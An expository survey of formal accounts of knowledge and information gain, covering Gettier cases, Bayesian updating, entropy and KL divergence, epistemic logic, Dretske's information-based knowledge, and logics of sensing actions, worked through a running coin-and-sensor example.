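# Formal accounts of knowledge and information gain for agents that act to learn

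## The question, the basic measures and one example

Formal accounts of knowledge and information gain are attempts to define precisely what it means for an agent to have learned something. An agent is anything that acts and takes in observations, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. Philosophers have worked on the question since antiquity, mostly by asking what it takes for a person to know that something is the case. In the twentieth century, logicians, statisticians and engineers added mathematical versions, and researchers in artificial intelligence looked for one that a machine could use. Some of what qualifies as learning under one account does not qualify under another.

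Storing data, holding a true belief and knowing seem to be different things. A weather station on an uninhabited island might write the temperature to a disk every hour, but most people would hesitate to say that the station knows last Tuesday was cold. Nothing in it amounts to a belief about Tuesday, and nothing it does depends on the contents of the disk. A true belief is more than a record, but it can still fall short of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of William, who flips a coin and confidently believes, on no particular basis, that it will land tails. It does, so his belief was true, but he was guessing.

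The distinction may not matter in practice to someone who passively receives information, but an agent that chooses its own observations has to settle it, because its standard for having learned also determines what it looks for. If the standard is the amount of data in memory, the agent can meet it easily by recording anything that keeps changing, even radio static. If the standard is firm belief, the agent can make up its mind and stop looking. If the standard is true belief, the agent can check its beliefs only by making more observations, so it still needs a rule for when the observations are good enough. The question also arises in descriptions without agents. Flint (2021), in *The accumulation of knowledge*, asks what it means, at the level of physics, for knowledge to build up in one region of a closed system.

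### Justified true belief and its counterexamples

On the traditional analysis, a person S knows that P if and only if P is true, S believes that P, and S is justified in believing that P. The third condition is meant to exclude William's guess.

Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, argued that justified true belief is not enough for knowledge. In one of his examples, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket, so he deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Unknown to Smith, he will get the job himself, and he also has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is therefore true and justified, but it is not knowledge.

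Philosophers responded with extra conditions, and Zagzebski (1994), in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems*, gave a recipe for constructing counterexamples to nearly all of them. It applies to any definition of knowledge as true belief plus something that usually accompanies truth but does not guarantee it. The recipe starts with a belief that meets the extra condition but is false through bad luck, then changes the case so that a second, unrelated piece of luck makes the belief true. For example, Mary sees her husband's brother in her husband's usual chair and mistakes him for her husband, who happens to be sitting across the room, out of her sight. She is right that her husband is in the living room, but she does not know it.

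The recipe fails if justification guarantees truth, but then the truth condition is redundant. Zagzebski also considers adding a condition against luck, but that would require specifying which kind of luck is incompatible with knowledge. *Gettier Cases and Gettier-Style Epistemic Luck* (2015) argues that the recipe is neither necessary nor sufficient for producing Gettier cases.

### Credences and Bayes' rule

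The traditional analysis uses outright belief, which is close to being sure or having settled the question. Most mathematical accounts start from degrees of confidence instead. The agent gives each hypothesis $h$ on a list a probability, called its credence in $h$, and the credences add up to 1.

The agent and its environment take turns. At each step the agent performs an action $a$, the environment returns an observation $o$, and the agent revises its credences before acting again. A rule that fixes what the agent does given what it has observed so far is its policy. The revision follows Bayes' rule:

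$$P(h \mid a, o) = \frac{P(o \mid h, a)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(o \mid h', a)\,P(h')}$$

The agent multiplies its credence in each hypothesis by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. $P(h)$ is the prior, the credence before the observation, and $P(h \mid a, o)$ is the posterior, the credence after it. The action appears only as a condition. What the agent sees when it looks under the bed is evidence about what is there, but the choice to look is not, assuming that the choice rested only on what the agent had already seen.

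Zagzebski retells a well-known case in which the inhabitants of a region have put up three barn facades for every real barn, and nobody can tell them apart from the road. Suppose a driver knows this, unlike the driver in the original story. Her prior that the next barn-like thing is a real barn is 1/4. From the road, she sees something that looks just like a barn. That observation has probability 1 whether the thing is a real barn or a facade, so her posterior is still 1/4 and looking has taught her nothing. If she gets out and walks round the back, her credence goes to 1 or to 0.

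### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

How uncertain was the driver, and how much did the walk round the back tell her? Both answers go back to Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. He asked for a measure of uncertainty $H$ with three properties. It should change continuously with the probabilities. Among equally likely outcomes it should grow with their number. And it should not matter whether a choice comes all at once or in stages: the uncertainty of the whole should equal that of the first stage plus the average uncertainty left for the second. Only one formula satisfies all three, up to the choice of unit. It is the entropy:

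$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$$

Entropy measures the uncertainty in a probability distribution, here in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely options. Shannon offered the uniqueness proof mainly to lend the definition some plausibility, and wrote that its real justification would lie in its implications. Entropy is zero only when one outcome is certain. With $n$ possible outcomes, its maximum is $\log_2 n$, reached when all are equally likely. The driver's prior of 1/4 and 3/4 has an entropy of about 0.81 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split.

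To measure what one variable tells an agent about another, take the entropy of $X$ for each value that $Y$ might have, and average these entropies according to how probable the values of $Y$ are. This average is the conditional entropy $H(X \mid Y)$, the uncertainty about $X$ that remains, on average, once the agent has learned $Y$. The difference is the mutual information:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

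Mutual information is the number of bits of uncertainty about one variable that learning the other removes, on average. The view from the road has zero mutual information with the question of whether the barn is real. The view from behind has 0.81 bits, which is all of the initial uncertainty. Mutual information is symmetric, so learning $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$ by as much, on average, as learning $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. It is zero only when the two are independent, and it is never negative, because learning $Y$ cannot, on average, increase the uncertainty about $X$.

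The qualification "on average" matters because a single observation can raise entropy. Suppose the driver asks a passer-by, who is three times as likely to nod if the barn is real as if it is a facade, and he nods. Her credence that the barn is real rises from 1/4 to 1/2. She has clearly learned something, but her entropy has risen from 0.81 bits to 1 bit. Measuring learning by the drop in entropy after each observation would therefore give a negative value for what she learned from the nod.

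The usual way round this is to measure how far the credences moved, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which Cover and Thomas, in *Elements of Information Theory*, call relative entropy:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The divergence $D(p \,\|\, q)$ measures how far the distribution $p$ is from the distribution $q$, and it is never negative. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because $D(p \,\|\, q)$ and $D(q \,\|\, p)$ generally differ. Information gain, without further qualification, means the divergence of posterior from prior, with the posterior in the place of $p$. By this measure, the nod gives about 0.21 bits. Finding a real barn behind the front gives 2 bits, and finding a facade gives only 0.42, since the driver already thought a facade likely. The expected information gain of an action is the average gain that the agent foresees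 before it sees the result.

The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ is the KL divergence of their joint distribution from the distribution they would have if they were independent and each kept its own probabilities.

### A coin, a sensor and a screen

The barn example introduced the formulas, but a smaller example is better for comparing whole accounts of knowledge because all its probabilities are known.

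A hidden coin is heads or tails with probability 1/2 each, and its side does not change. The agent has three actions. It can LOOK, which gives a sensor report of the side that is right with probability 0.9 whichever side is up. It can WATCH a screen, which shows a fresh random number from 1 to 16, all equally likely and unrelated to the coin. Or it can BET on a side, which pays 1 if the side is right and 0 otherwise. The agent does not see the result of a bet until the end, so it cannot use bets to learn about the coin. It knows how all of this works but not which side of the coin is up.

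The coin has an entropy of $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. The sensor's report also has an entropy of 1 bit, because before looking the agent should expect "heads" with probability $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$. Some of the uncertainty about the report comes from the sensor's errors, so a report does not settle the state of the coin even though the two entropies are equal. The number on the screen has an entropy of $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits.

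### Five questions for any account

Most philosophers think that what is known must be true, and they call knowledge factive for that reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allan Hazlett disagrees, partly because people say things like the spectators "knew" the home team would lose, even when it came back and won. Most other philosophers treat this as exaggeration. The sensor reports the wrong side one time in ten, and an agent that correctly updates its credences on a wrong report becomes more confident of a falsehood. Its information gain is the same number of bits as if the report had been right. So if knowledge is factive, information gain measures something other than knowledge.

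Noise is the randomness in observations that would remain even if the agent knew exactly how its environment works. The screen produces only noise, in an endless series of numbers that each carry four times the entropy of the coin. The traditional analysis counts observations of this noise as knowledge. If the screen has just shown 11, then it is true that it showed 11, and the agent believes it on excellent grounds, so the agent has gained a piece of knowledge. It will gain another at the next step and still be no closer to knowing anything about the coin.

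Another question is whether a learner must be able to use what it has. The weather station has data but can do nothing with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a human case from Colin Radford. Albert, quizzed on English history, correctly answers that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603, but he thinks he is guessing. He gets most of the other questions right too, so he evidently learned the dates at some point. Radford held that Albert knows the date without believing it. But if Albert would not bet on his answer, an account that equates knowing a fact with being able to act on it may well deny that he knows the date.

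In the coin example, whoever sets up the problem supplies the list of possibilities. Elsewhere, failing to say where the list comes from is a serious gap, as one of Zagzebski's cases shows. Dr Jones concludes that her patient has virus X, based on a blood test and on symptoms that fit no other known virus. The cause is an unknown virus, which could not have been on her list. Bayes' rule would not have helped her, because a hypothesis with a prior of zero keeps a credence of zero whatever the agent observes, and a hypothesis that nobody has thought of has no prior at all. Some philosophers require the knower to rule out only the "relevant" alternatives to what she believes, but they must then explain what makes an alternative relevant.

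The last question is whether the account can guide an agent's actions. The traditional analysis tests a belief that somebody already has. Entropy and related measures assign numbers to observations, but those numbers alone don't determine whether the agent should LOOK again or stop and BET. Some philosophers think that practical stakes also affect what an agent knows. In two of Jason Stanley's cases, Hannah remembers that her bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. With no bills due, she says she knows that it will be open tomorrow. With a bill due and little in her account, she says on the same evidence that she does not know. Stanley concludes that the more important a question is, the harder it is to know the answer. If he is right, an agent betting its savings on the coin would need better evidence to know the side than an agent betting for a single point.

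## Epistemic logic and knowledge as excluded alternatives

The driver outside the barn front did not know that the barn was real, because a facade would have looked the same to her. In 1962 the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka gave a general definition based on this idea, in which an agent knows a proposition when it is true in every situation compatible with the agent's information. According to *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995), his *Knowledge and Belief* was the first book-length treatment of epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge. His definition depends only on which possibilities the agent's information excludes, and not on justification or degrees of confidence.

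### Four worlds for one coin

Logicians call the situations possible worlds. A possible world is a way things could be, described in just enough detail to settle every question under discussion. If the agent in the coin example LOOKs once, the questions are which side is up and what the sensor reports, so there are four worlds.

| World | Side up | Report | Probability before looking |
|---|---|---|---|
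| $w_1$ | heads | heads | 0.45 |
| $w_2$ | heads | tails | 0.05 |
| $w_3$ | tails | heads | 0.05 |
| $w_4$ | tails | tails | 0.45 |

An accessibility relation $R$ connects the worlds. $w R w'$ means that an agent in $w$ has no information that rules out being in $w'$. The operator $K$ stands for "the agent knows that", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives its truth condition as follows, where $w \models \varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true in $w$:

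$$w \models K\varphi \iff w' \models \varphi \text{ for every } w' \text{ such that } w R w'$$

Suppose the coin is heads and the sensor reports heads, so the actual world is $w_1$. The agent sees the report, which excludes $w_2$ and $w_4$ and leaves $w_1$ and $w_3$ accessible. The report is "heads" in both, so the agent knows what the sensor reported. But the coin is heads in $w_1$ and tails in $w_3$, so the agent does not know that the coin is heads, even though its credence in heads is now 0.9. Three looks with independent errors, all reporting heads, would raise the credence to 729/730, and the agent still would not know. With a perfect sensor, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are not possible, so only $w_1$ is accessible after the report, and the agent knows that the coin is heads.

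This makes the definition a poor guide to action on its own. An agent that wanted only to know the side would have no reason to LOOK with the noisy sensor, since looking would bring it no closer to knowing. An agent that wanted to know as many things as possible could just WATCH the screen, as it could under the traditional analysis. But the noisy report is still useful to an agent about to BET.

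### Axioms for knowledge

Epistemic logicians argue about which general principles $K$ should obey, and four come up often. Each of the last three holds in a set of worlds, whatever else is true there, exactly when the accessibility relation has a corresponding property.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words | Condition on $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | $K(\varphi \to \psi) \to (K\varphi \to K\psi)$ | An agent that knows an implication and its first part knows its second part | None |
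| T | $K\varphi \to \varphi$ | Whatever an agent knows is true | Every world is accessible from itself |
| 4 | $K\varphi \to KK\varphi$ | An agent that knows something knows that it knows it | If $wRw'$ and $w'Rw''$, then $wRw''$ |
| 5 | $\neg K\varphi \to K\neg K\varphi$ | An agent that does not know something knows that it does not | If $wRw'$ and $wRw''$, then $w'Rw''$ |

T holds if every world is accessible from itself, because whatever is true in all the worlds accessible from $w$ is then true in $w$. T makes knowledge factive. Even in $w_3$, where the sensor is wrong, the agent does not come to know a falsehood, because it knows only that the sensor gave its report.

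K, T and 4 make up the logic S4, while K, T and 5 make up the stronger logic S5, in which 4 follows from the other axioms. S5 is the right logic if $R$ connects exactly those worlds that the agent cannot tell apart. Such a relation sorts the worlds into groups, here $w_1$ with $w_3$ and $w_2$ with $w_4$. The agent knows which group it is in, but not which world within that group.

Axiom 5 is plausible in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where Zoe is next to a yard that she cannot see into. She can hear a hen that always clucks, but if there is a dog, it never barks. Zoe knows that there is a hen, does not know whether there is a dog, and knows that she does not know. The axiom is much less plausible for Dr Jones and her unknown virus. She did not know that the cause was virus X, since it was not, but she was hardly aware of not knowing. Unlike Zoe, she was ignorant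 about a possibility that was not already on her list. Standard epistemic logic starts from a fixed stock of basic propositions that is assumed to be complete, so it cannot represent an agent that meets a new one.

### Knowledge in the state of a machine

In the 1980s computer scientists adapted the definition to machines. An engineer may be unsure what counts as a machine's "information" but can say what state the machine is in. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, considered systems of several components in an environment. The local state of a component is whatever is going on inside it, and the global state consists of all the local states plus the state of the environment. A run is one complete history that the system could have, and a point $(r, m)$ is a time $m$ in a run $r$. Points take the place of possible worlds. In the notation of the 1995 book, where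 $r_i(m)$ is the local state of component $i$ at that point:

$$(r,m) \models K_i\varphi \iff (r',m') \models \varphi \text{ for every point } (r',m') \text{ with } r'_i(m') = r_i(m)$$

A component knows whatever holds at every point where its local state is the same as its current one. Having the same local state is an equivalence relation, so all the S5 axioms hold.

The definition is useful for designing communication protocols. In a running example in the book by Fagin and colleagues, a sender must send a receiver one bit over a line that may lose any message. The sender repeats the bit every round until an acknowledgement arrives. The receiver knows the bit as soon as it gets it, but the sender does not know that the receiver has it until an acknowledgement gets through. The receiver never knows that its acknowledgement has arrived, because when messages stop coming, the sender may have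 stopped sending or the line may have lost everything it sent. If the sender acknowledged the acknowledgement, the receiver could learn that its own had arrived, but the sender would not know whether the receiver had learned this.

A machine's knowledge also depends on its memory. Suppose the coin agent has a perfect sensor but can store only one observation. After it LOOKs, it knows the side. If it then WATCHes the screen and sees 11, the number overwrites the report. The state "11" occurs both when the coin is heads and when it is tails, so the agent no longer knows the side. Never forgetting anything takes unlimited memory in general, as Fagin and colleagues point out, so real machines normally forget. The definition describes knowledge at a point, and logics of action must also describe how actions change it.

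A thermostat can have knowledge of this kind. If its switch closes exactly when the room is below 18 degrees, the state "closed" occurs only at points where the room is that cold. A thermostat in that state therefore knows that the room is below 18 degrees, but not whether it is 17 or 5. The weather station on its island knows that last Tuesday was cold, provided that its disk holds no wrong reading in any run. Fagin and colleagues are willing to ascribe knowledge even to wires.

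Most people would find this use of "know" odd, though how odd it seems depends partly on who is using the word. Fagin and colleagues call their notion external because someone reasoning about the system ascribes the knowledge. The component need not compute it or be able to answer questions with it. Engineers usually mean the same thing when they say that one process "doesn't know" that another has failed. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, had already argued that ascribing beliefs and wants to machines is sometimes correct, if done conservatively.

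A more serious worry is that the outsider also chooses the runs. If we add a single run in which the thermostat's switch jams shut on a hot day, "closed" occurs at a point where the room is warm. The thermostat then does not know that the room is cold, even in the runs where it works perfectly. Fagin and colleagues leave the choice of runs to the system's designer or analyst, which is probably fine for engineering. But an account that treats knowledge as a fact about the thermostat itself should depend less on the analyst.

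### Dretske's requirement of certainty

The philosopher Fred Dretske wanted exactly that, and in 1981 he tried to build it out of information. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines when a signal $r$ carries the information that some thing $s$ has a property $F$. It does so if and only if

$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad P(s \text{ is } F \mid k) < 1$$

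where $k$ is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. When there are finitely many worlds and each has a positive probability, a probability of 1 means that the signal and $k$ leave no world in which $s$ is not $F$. The condition then matches Hintikka's. A report of "heads" from the noisy sensor does not carry the information that the coin is heads, and the same report from a perfect sensor does.

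Dretske then defines knowledge as belief that information causes or sustains. Suppose a friend has agreed to announce himself with three quick knocks, a pause and three more. If that pattern makes you believe that he has arrived, you know it. If any knock would have convinced you, you don't know it, because a knock alone carries no information about who is knocking. The weather station has information but no beliefs, so it has no knowledge by this definition, which agrees with ordinary judgement. A frog or a dog may well have knowledge, since the definition does not require reasons. The definition also handles the case of Smith and his ten coins. Smith can have good reasons to believe that Jones will get the job, but he cannot have the information that Jones will get it, because that is false.

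Axiom 4 fails because the believer can know something without knowing that it knows. It needs the right signal, but it does not need information about whether the signal was the right one. Jaeger (2004) classes the theory as externalist for this kind of reason, since what turns a belief into knowledge may be something the believer cannot check.

Dretske gives three reasons for requiring a probability of 1, and the coin can illustrate two of them. Suppose that 0.9 were enough. With two coins and two noisy sensors, the agent could have the information that the first coin is heads and the information that the second is heads, but not the information that both are, because the probability of that is only 0.81. Or suppose that a friend reads the sensor and passes the report on, also getting it right nine times in ten. Each step meets the standard, but the message that reaches the agent is right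 with probability 0.82, so the agent does not receive the information. Dretske's third reason is that any lower threshold would be arbitrary. If someone draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you cannot know from the contents of the bag alone that the ball is red, and you still could not if there were 940 red balls and 6 white ones.

One objection is that real signals never reach a probability of 1. In *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book, Suppes observes that no Geiger counter in serious experiments is ever 100% efficient. Every counter misses some particles and sometimes clicks when none is there. Dretske had written that an attendant who reads the gauge on a boiler knows the pressure. Suppes replies that the attendant could know at most the reading, which is what the four worlds imply about the coin. He is also unpersuaded by the arguments about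 two coins and relayed reports, because a conclusion that rests on several doubtful premises should be more doubtful than any of them, and copies of copies get worse.

Suppes seems right about information. People say they have information about a lawyer's whereabouts when they know only that he is probably on the East Coast, and the noisy report has mutual information with the side of the coin. But Suppes himself says such beliefs fall short of strict knowledge, and he has no answer to the bag-of-balls example. One could accept his view of information and Dretske's view of knowledge, and that would bring back the original worry that, with senses like ours, nobody knows much.

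Dretske replies that measuring information always involves holding some things fixed. The spring in a voltmeter could weaken, or a prankster could interfere with the wires, but nobody counts these possibilities when working out what the needle shows. Dretske calls the fixed background the channel conditions and gives departures from it a probability of zero. He compares this to calling a refrigerator empty without counting the air molecules. Epistemologists call the excluded possibilities irrelevant alternatives, and Goldman (1976) uses the idea to define knowledge. On his account, to know that something is so is to distinguish its truth from the relevant alternatives. You cannot know by sight that Jimmy is at the door if he has a twin who sometimes comes home at this hour, but the mere possibility of a twin does not matter if he has none.

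The reply works for voltmeters with sound springs, but it helps much less with the coin, whose sensor gives a wrong report one time in ten while working as designed. Suppes makes the same point about measurement in general, where some error remains after the experimenter has dealt with every cause that can be found. If such errors count as irrelevant, a single correct report from a sensor that is right 51% of the time would be enough for knowledge. If they count as relevant, the boiler attendant does not know the pressure. Dretske admits that deciding what to hold fixed is partly pragmatic, and argues that our ordinary concept of knowledge contains the same pragmatic element. He may well be right, but this means his definition also needs somebody to choose the possibilities, just as the engineer chooses the runs.

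The relevant alternatives view also raises a problem for axiom K. Suppose Herman is at a football game. On Dretske's view, he knows that there is a game in front of him, since the possibility that he is hallucinating all of it is irrelevant. He also knows that if he is watching a real game, he is not hallucinating it. By K, he therefore knows that he is not hallucinating, although nothing in his experience could rule out that he is. One response is to give up K, but Stine (1976) argued, against the trend of the time, that proper attention to relevant alternatives tends to support K. In terms of possible worlds, if Herman is not hallucinating in any relevant world, he knows that he is not hallucinating without having to rule anything out, which may not be a satisfying way to come to know something.

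### Logical omniscience and two repairs

Axiom K is harder to accept in mathematics. For example, 8,633 is 89 times 97. Arithmetic is the same in every possible world, so this is true in every world an agent considers possible, and every agent therefore knows it, including the thermostat. In general, the agents of epistemic logic know every logical truth and every consequence of what they know, a problem logicians call logical omniscience. Choosing a different accessibility relation does not help, because K holds for all of them. Measures of information gain have the same problem, since an ideal Bayesian gains no information from doing a calculation.

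Logical omniscience is mostly harmless when an engineer ascribes knowledge to a component from outside, because "the component knows a fact" means only that the component's state guarantees that fact. It becomes a problem when the agent has to use what it knows. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, give the example of computer security, where codes may be safe only because an attacker cannot factor a very large number. But in the standard logic, the attacker already knows the factors.

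One repair adds awareness. Each world $w$ has a set $\mathcal{A}(w)$ of sentences that the agent is aware of, and the agent knows $\varphi$ if and only if $\varphi$ is in $\mathcal{A}(w)$ and is true in every world the agent considers possible. The thermostat then no longer knows arithmetic, because it is aware of no sentences about numbers. This treatment is sensible for an agent that lacks a concept, but less convincing for a student who understands "97 divides 8,633" and has not yet done the division. The sentence is true in every world and she is aware of it, so by this definition she already knows it. To avoid this, "aware of" would have to mean something like "has worked out", but the formalism does not describe how an agent works anything out.

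The second repair, algorithmic knowledge, gives the agent a procedure that takes a sentence and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent knows the sentence when the answer is "Yes". In the original version the procedure also receives the agent's local state, so the coin agent's procedure could use the report. For a student who can do only short calculations, the procedure returns "Yes" for a sentence about a small number and "?" for one about a large number. The definition by itself does not guarantee truth, since an agent whose procedure returned "Yes" for every sentence would "know" falsehoods too. This is why sound procedures are of interest. A sound procedure returns "Yes" only for sentences that are true in every world the agent considers possible, and "No" only for sentences that are false in at least one of those worlds.

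Both repairs are very permissive. For any finite list of sentences, Halpern and Pucella show how to construct an agent of either type that knows exactly the sentences on the list. For awareness, they use an agent that considers no world possible. Every sentence is then trivially true in all the worlds it considers, so the awareness set alone determines what it knows. It follows that none of the four axioms holds for every such agent, and the logic of knowledge reduces to ordinary logic with an extra symbol. If the agent must consider at least one world possible, an agent with an awareness set can no longer know both a sentence and its negation, though it can still know "p and q" without knowing p.

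For an agent that acts to learn, algorithmic knowledge with a sound procedure seems the better of the two. It gives the agent answers it can use, and it makes what the agent knows depend on the computation it can do as well as on what it has observed. The drawback is that two agents with identical observations may know different things because one has a faster procedure, although this is also true of people. Someone also has to establish that the procedure is sound. For a simple machine, this will normally be the designer.

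## Logics of actions that bring knowledge

A definition of knowledge at a single moment does not explain how an agent comes to know the side of the coin. Most early work on planning in artificial intelligence avoided this question by assuming that the agent already knew everything relevant to its task. Moore (1985), in *A Formal Theory Of Knowledge and Action*, pointed out that an agent without complete knowledge must also work out whether it has the information it needs to carry out a plan, and what it could do to get any information it lacks.

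### Plans that need knowledge

One of Robert Moore's examples is a locked safe. Almost anyone is physically able to dial the combination that opens it, but it would be misleading to say that almost anyone could open the safe this way. Someone with the combination on a piece of paper could open the safe by reading the paper and then dialling the combination.

The main thesis of Moore's *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics* (1985), a report on the same research, is that the only knowledge an action requires is knowledge of which action to take. You might know that to call Smith you must dial Smith's number, but not know whether that means dialling 221-1111 or 221-1112. "Dial Smith's number" picks out different actions in different possible worlds, whereas "dial 221-1112" is a rigid designator, meaning that it picks out the same action in all of them. An agent knows which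 action a description refers to if some rigid designator refers to the same action as the description in every world the agent considers possible. In the coin example, before the agent looks, "BET on the side that is up" means betting on heads in some of these worlds and on tails in others, so the agent does not know which action it would have to take.

An agent with a longer plan does not need to know every step in advance. Moore's definition of what an agent can achieve allows for this. In simplified notation, where $[x]P$ means that $P$ would be true after the agent did $x$, and $x;\beta$ means doing $x$ and then $\beta$:

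$$\text{Can}(\alpha, P) \iff \exists x\, K\big(x = \alpha \wedge [x]P\big) \ \text{ or } \ \exists x\, \exists \beta\, K\big(\alpha = (x;\beta) \wedge [x]\,\text{Can}(\beta, P)\big)$$

The first option covers simple actions, where the agent knows which action $\alpha$ is and knows that it would bring about $P$. The second covers plans with several steps, where the agent knows what to do first and knows that it will then be able to achieve $P$ by carrying out the rest. The person with the piece of paper meets the second condition but not the first.

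Plans like this often depend on axiom 4, by which an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it. Suppose an action requires two pieces of information, and the agent has one and can look up the other. To see that the plan will work, the agent must foresee that it will still have the first piece after looking up the second, so it must know that it has the first piece now. Moore therefore keeps axiom 4 but rejects axiom 5, because axiom 5 fails for people with mistaken beliefs, such as Dr Jones.

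Moore also wanted to explain why some actions work as tests. Dipping litmus paper in a solution has a result the agent can see, the colour of the paper, which depends on something it can't see, the acidity of the solution. Someone who later finds the red paper on a table learns only that the paper is red. To learn about the solution, he must also know that somebody has just performed the test and how the colour depends on the acidity. Moore aimed to derive from general principles about knowledge and action that litmus tests give knowledge of acidity, rather than simply add this as a rule. His derivation also needs the agent to know that the test leaves the acidity unchanged, because otherwise the agent would learn only that the solution was acid before the test.

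### How sensing changes the alternatives

Scherl and Levesque (2003), in *Knowledge, action, and the frame problem*, gave the standard rule for how knowledge changes when an agent acts. The rule belongs to the situation calculus, a logic in which a situation is a starting state together with all the actions performed since. The situation that results from doing $a$ in $s$ is $do(a, s)$. A sensing action is one that changes what the agent knows, whether or not it changes anything else. As Khan and Soutchanski (2019), in *Towards A Logical Account of Epistemic Causality*, restate the rule, a situation $s^*$ is an alternative to $do(a,s)$ for the agent if and only if there is a situation $s'$ such that:

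- $s'$ was an alternative to $s$ before the action;
- $s^* = do(a, s')$, and $a$ is possible in $s'$;
- if $a$ is a sensing action, the sensor gives the same result in $s'$ as in $s$.

Suppose the coin is heads up and the sensor is perfect. The agent starts in situation $H$, where the coin is heads up, but cannot tell it from $T$, where the coin is tails up, so both are alternatives. LOOK is possible in both, so afterwards the agent might be in $do(\text{LOOK}, H)$ or $do(\text{LOOK}, T)$. The sensor reads "heads" in $H$ and "tails" in $T$. Since the agent started in $H$, the reading is "heads", which rules out $do(\text{LOOK}, T)$, and the agent now knows that the coin is heads up.

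Under this rule, an action without a sensor result removes only the alternatives in which the action would have been impossible, though the agent does come to know that it has performed the action. Following a suggestion of Moore's, we can treat the outcome of a chance event as fixed in advance but unknown. If the agent WATCHes the screen, there are 32 starting situations, one for each combination of a side and a number. When the screen shows 11, two alternatives remain, one with heads up and one with tails up.

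A two-step plan is to LOOK, then BET on heads if the report is "heads" and on tails otherwise. At the start, the agent does not know which bet it will make. But it can work out that if it is in $H$, it will know after looking that the coin is heads, and so will know that the rest of the plan is to bet on heads, which wins. If it is in $T$, the same holds for tails. The plan therefore meets Moore's second condition in both alternatives, and the agent knows from the start that it can win. It has no such guarantee if it bets without looking, whichever side it chooses.

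If the sensor is right only nine times in ten, the agent can still carry out the plan, because it will always know what the sensor reported. But it no longer knows that it will win, so under Moore's definition it is not able to win. An agent that bets without looking is also not able to win under that definition, although looking first raises the chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.9. The logic needs probabilities to represent that difference, and some later versions of the situation calculus have them.

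The rule also assumes that the agent notices every action and knows how actions work. Khan and Soutchanski give an example in which an agent meets these assumptions but still lacks knowledge. A driverless car drives to a junction and turns, a hacker corrupts its collision avoidance system, and the car drives to another junction and turns again. Turning with a corrupted system damages the car. The car's controller knows that all five actions occurred and that the car is now damaged, but not whether the system was already corrupted at the start. If it was, the first turn caused the damage. If it wasn't, the hacker's attack and the second turn did. The controller cannot determine which explanation is right by observing actions alone, because the same five actions occurred in both.

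Another restriction is that the agent can gain knowledge through sensing but can never revise it. This causes no problems as long as everything the agent takes itself to know is true, since the actual situation is then always among the alternatives. But if the agent starts out wrongly certain that the coin is tails, a perfect report of "heads" leaves it with no alternatives, and by the definition it then trivially "knows" everything.

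### Actions that remove knowledge

Actions can reduce an agent's knowledge of the world as well as add to it. In *Knowledge and the Action Description Language A*, Lobo, Mendez and Taylor designed a small language for describing both kinds of action. The statement "$a$ causes $f$ if $p$" describes an ordinary effect, "$a$ causes to know $f$ if $p$" describes sensing, and "$a$ may affect $f$ if $p$" describes an action with an unpredictable outcome, such as tossing a coin.

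Suppose we give the coin agent a fourth action, TOSS. It LOOKs with a perfect sensor, sees heads, and then TOSSes the coin. Its single alternative splits into two, one for each way the coin might land, so it no longer knows which side is up. Unlike the machine with room for only one observation, this agent has forgotten nothing. It still knows that the coin was heads before the toss, but that no longer helps it bet. It can be sure of winning if it TOSSes and then LOOKs, but not if it does them in the opposite order.

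Order matters in the same way for a robot that has to change the bulb in a halogen lamp. If the lamp is on during the change, the heat burns out the robot's circuits. A robot that doesn't know whether the switch is on has no fixed sequence of actions that is sure to work, because flipping the switch first prevents the damage if the switch is on but causes it if the switch is off. The robot has to check the switch and then choose whether to flip it. If the choice comes before the check, the robot doesn't know whether the condition "the switch is off" is true, and the plan fails.

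Lobo and colleagues also show that an agent can learn from a sensing action that seems to have given it no information. For example, a newly activated robot does not know which way it is facing. It can see whether the door is open only if it is facing the door. If it looks and still does not know whether the door is open, it learns that it is facing some other way.

### Truths that become false when learned

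In dynamic epistemic logic, which studies how events change knowledge, the simplest event is a public announcement. This is a true statement that all the agents hear, and that they all know the others have heard. Its effect is to delete every world in which the statement was false before the announcement. Where $[!\varphi]\psi$ means that $\psi$ is true after an announcement of $\varphi$, and $M|\varphi$ is what remains of the set of worlds $M$ after the deletion:

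$$M, w \models [!\varphi]\psi \iff M, w \not\models \varphi \ \text{ or } \ M|\varphi,\, w \models \psi$$

The first option covers worlds where $\varphi$ is false, so nobody could truthfully announce it. For the coin agent, a truthful announcement that the coin is heads has the same effect as looking with a perfect sensor.

An agent can hear a true statement, accept it, and still not know it afterward, because the announcement itself can make the statement false. Suppose the coin is heads, the agent has not looked, and someone tells it, "The coin is heads and you do not know it." If $h$ means "the coin is heads", this statement is $h \wedge \neg Kh$. It is true in the heads world, where the agent considers both sides possible, and false in the tails world. The announcement therefore deletes the tails world, so the agent now knows that the coin is heads. This makes $\neg Kh$ false, and with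 it the whole statement.

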